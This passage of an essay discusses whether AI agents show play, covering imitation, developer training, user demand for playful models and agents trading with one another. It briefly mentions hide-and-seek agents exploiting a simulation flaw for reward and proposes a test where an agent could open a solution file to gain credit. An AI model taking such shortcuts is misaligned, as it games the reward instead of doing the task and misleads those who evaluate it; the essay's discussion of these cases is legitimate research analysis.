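AlphaZero seems to fail Suits's test, although it was built only to play games. It never accepted a less efficient way to reach checkmate, because the software allowed only legal moves. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes took a shortcut, since their reward was the same whether they used a clever strategy or exploited a flaw in the simulation.

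Language models come closer. One of Szeider's Grok agents investigated creativity by imposing constraints on itself, and some of the agents that experimented on themselves stopped using a tool to see what would happen. These agents made their work harder than it had to be, although scientists also do this in controlled experiments, where the obstacle is necessary for the result. Claude Opus 5's favorite tasks included stories and mathematical constructions with constraints, but whoever wrote the task set them.

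To test for the lusory attitude, researchers could give an agent a puzzle and a file containing the solution, with full credit for the right answer however the agent found it. An agent interested only in the credit should open the file. One that left the file closed and worked through the puzzle would be accepting an unnecessary obstacle. The researchers would have to rule out a trained habit of treating the use of such files as cheating, perhaps by telling the agent it may open the file.

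### Imitation and where a habit comes from

Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for his agents' behavior is that they were trained on human text. People have written many stories in which a machine gains its freedom and wonders whether it is conscious. A model trained to continue text could produce such a scene after the words "You have complete freedom" without any drive to explore the subject.

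Training on human text can't fully explain this behavior, though. All six models learned from huge amounts of human text, yet GPT-5 always started a project and Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophized. Much of the difference probably comes from their developers' later training, which would make the behavior a product of design as well as imitation, but no more spontaneous.

The opposing argument is that a behavior's origin doesn't decide whether it is play. A child who learns hopscotch by copying older children is still playing, and so is a kitten that pounces, though it didn't invent pouncing. So a habit that began as imitation could become play if the agent now seeks it out for its own sake. I find this persuasive as a point about definitions, but it leaves open whether any language model has come to seek out a habit in this way.

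Researchers could train a model on text without stories about conscious machines and see whether it still turned to that subject when left alone. If it didn't, they would know that the habit came from those stories, but it could still be play, since children also learn hopscotch from others. Whether it is play depends on how the habit works now, which the test with colored commands addresses. A model with its own taste for an activity should still favor it under a meaningless name, while a model that only imitated people should favor it when the wording suggests that people would enjoy it.

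The next experiment planned at AI Ludens wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities. It would remove the threat of death and count varied, creative behavior as play and repetitive behavior as malfunction. But human writing is varied, so a good imitation of it would be varied too.

### The people who want playful machines

AI models keep their playful manner today mainly because people want them to have it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, includes curiosity among the traits the company hopes Claude will have and says Claude should be able to have fun and play where appropriate. The document came too late to have influenced the 2025 conversations, but Anthropic had been training its models to show curiosity since 2024.

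The evidence that users reward these traits is mixed. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder, and the company restored the old one for paying customers within days. But those users wanted warmth, which isn't the same as play. Few of ChatGPT's responses came from the playful "Nerdy" personality behind the goblins, but that is a poor measure of demand because many people never change the default settings.

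A model's tone also depends on its work. Anthropic used an automated tool to judge the emotional tone of Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 20,000 conversations on its chat site and as many sessions with its coding tool. The tone was positive in 24.0 percent of the chats but only 6.6 percent of the coding sessions. In coding, a positive tone nearly always followed a success or a user's approval. In the chats, it also came from life coaching and users' curious questions. The comparison shows that one model can be much less expressive where people mainly want working code, though a positive tone isn't the same as play.

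### Agents with no human audience

Agents that deal only with other agents would lose this source of support. Domestication protects a charming trait while there are people to enjoy it, and there are none when two agents negotiate delivery dates with each other.

Replies also take more computing as a conversation gets longer, because a model has to read everything written so far before each one. With 200-token messages, the models read a total of 4,200 tokens over a 7-message conversation and 87,000 over a 30-message one. Developers can store and reuse some of this work, but an owner who pays for the computing still has a reason to end the exchange of blessings.

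Playfulness could last for some time anyway, because developers often sell one model for many purposes. The same model might write a story for a teenager and a schedule for a warehouse. OpenAI's goblins spread to settings where nobody had asked for playfulness. But once agents did enough business with one another, a developer could profit from training a separate model that wrote as little as possible.

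A preference for inventive work is more likely to survive than a playful manner, because an agent that tries unusual designs may find one worth selling. Even Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, doesn't show that playful conversation can survive without people, because people run the agents there and read their posts.

An extension of Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market could test this directly. Researchers would start two markets with the same mix of terse and playful agents and charge them all for tokens. In one market, people would read the agents' conversations and choose which agents to copy. In the other, software would copy the agents that earned the most by trading with one another. If playful agents lasted only in the first market, that would mean human demand had kept them. If they also lasted in the second, researchers would then need to find out whether playfulness helped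 them trade or was a by-product of something else that did.
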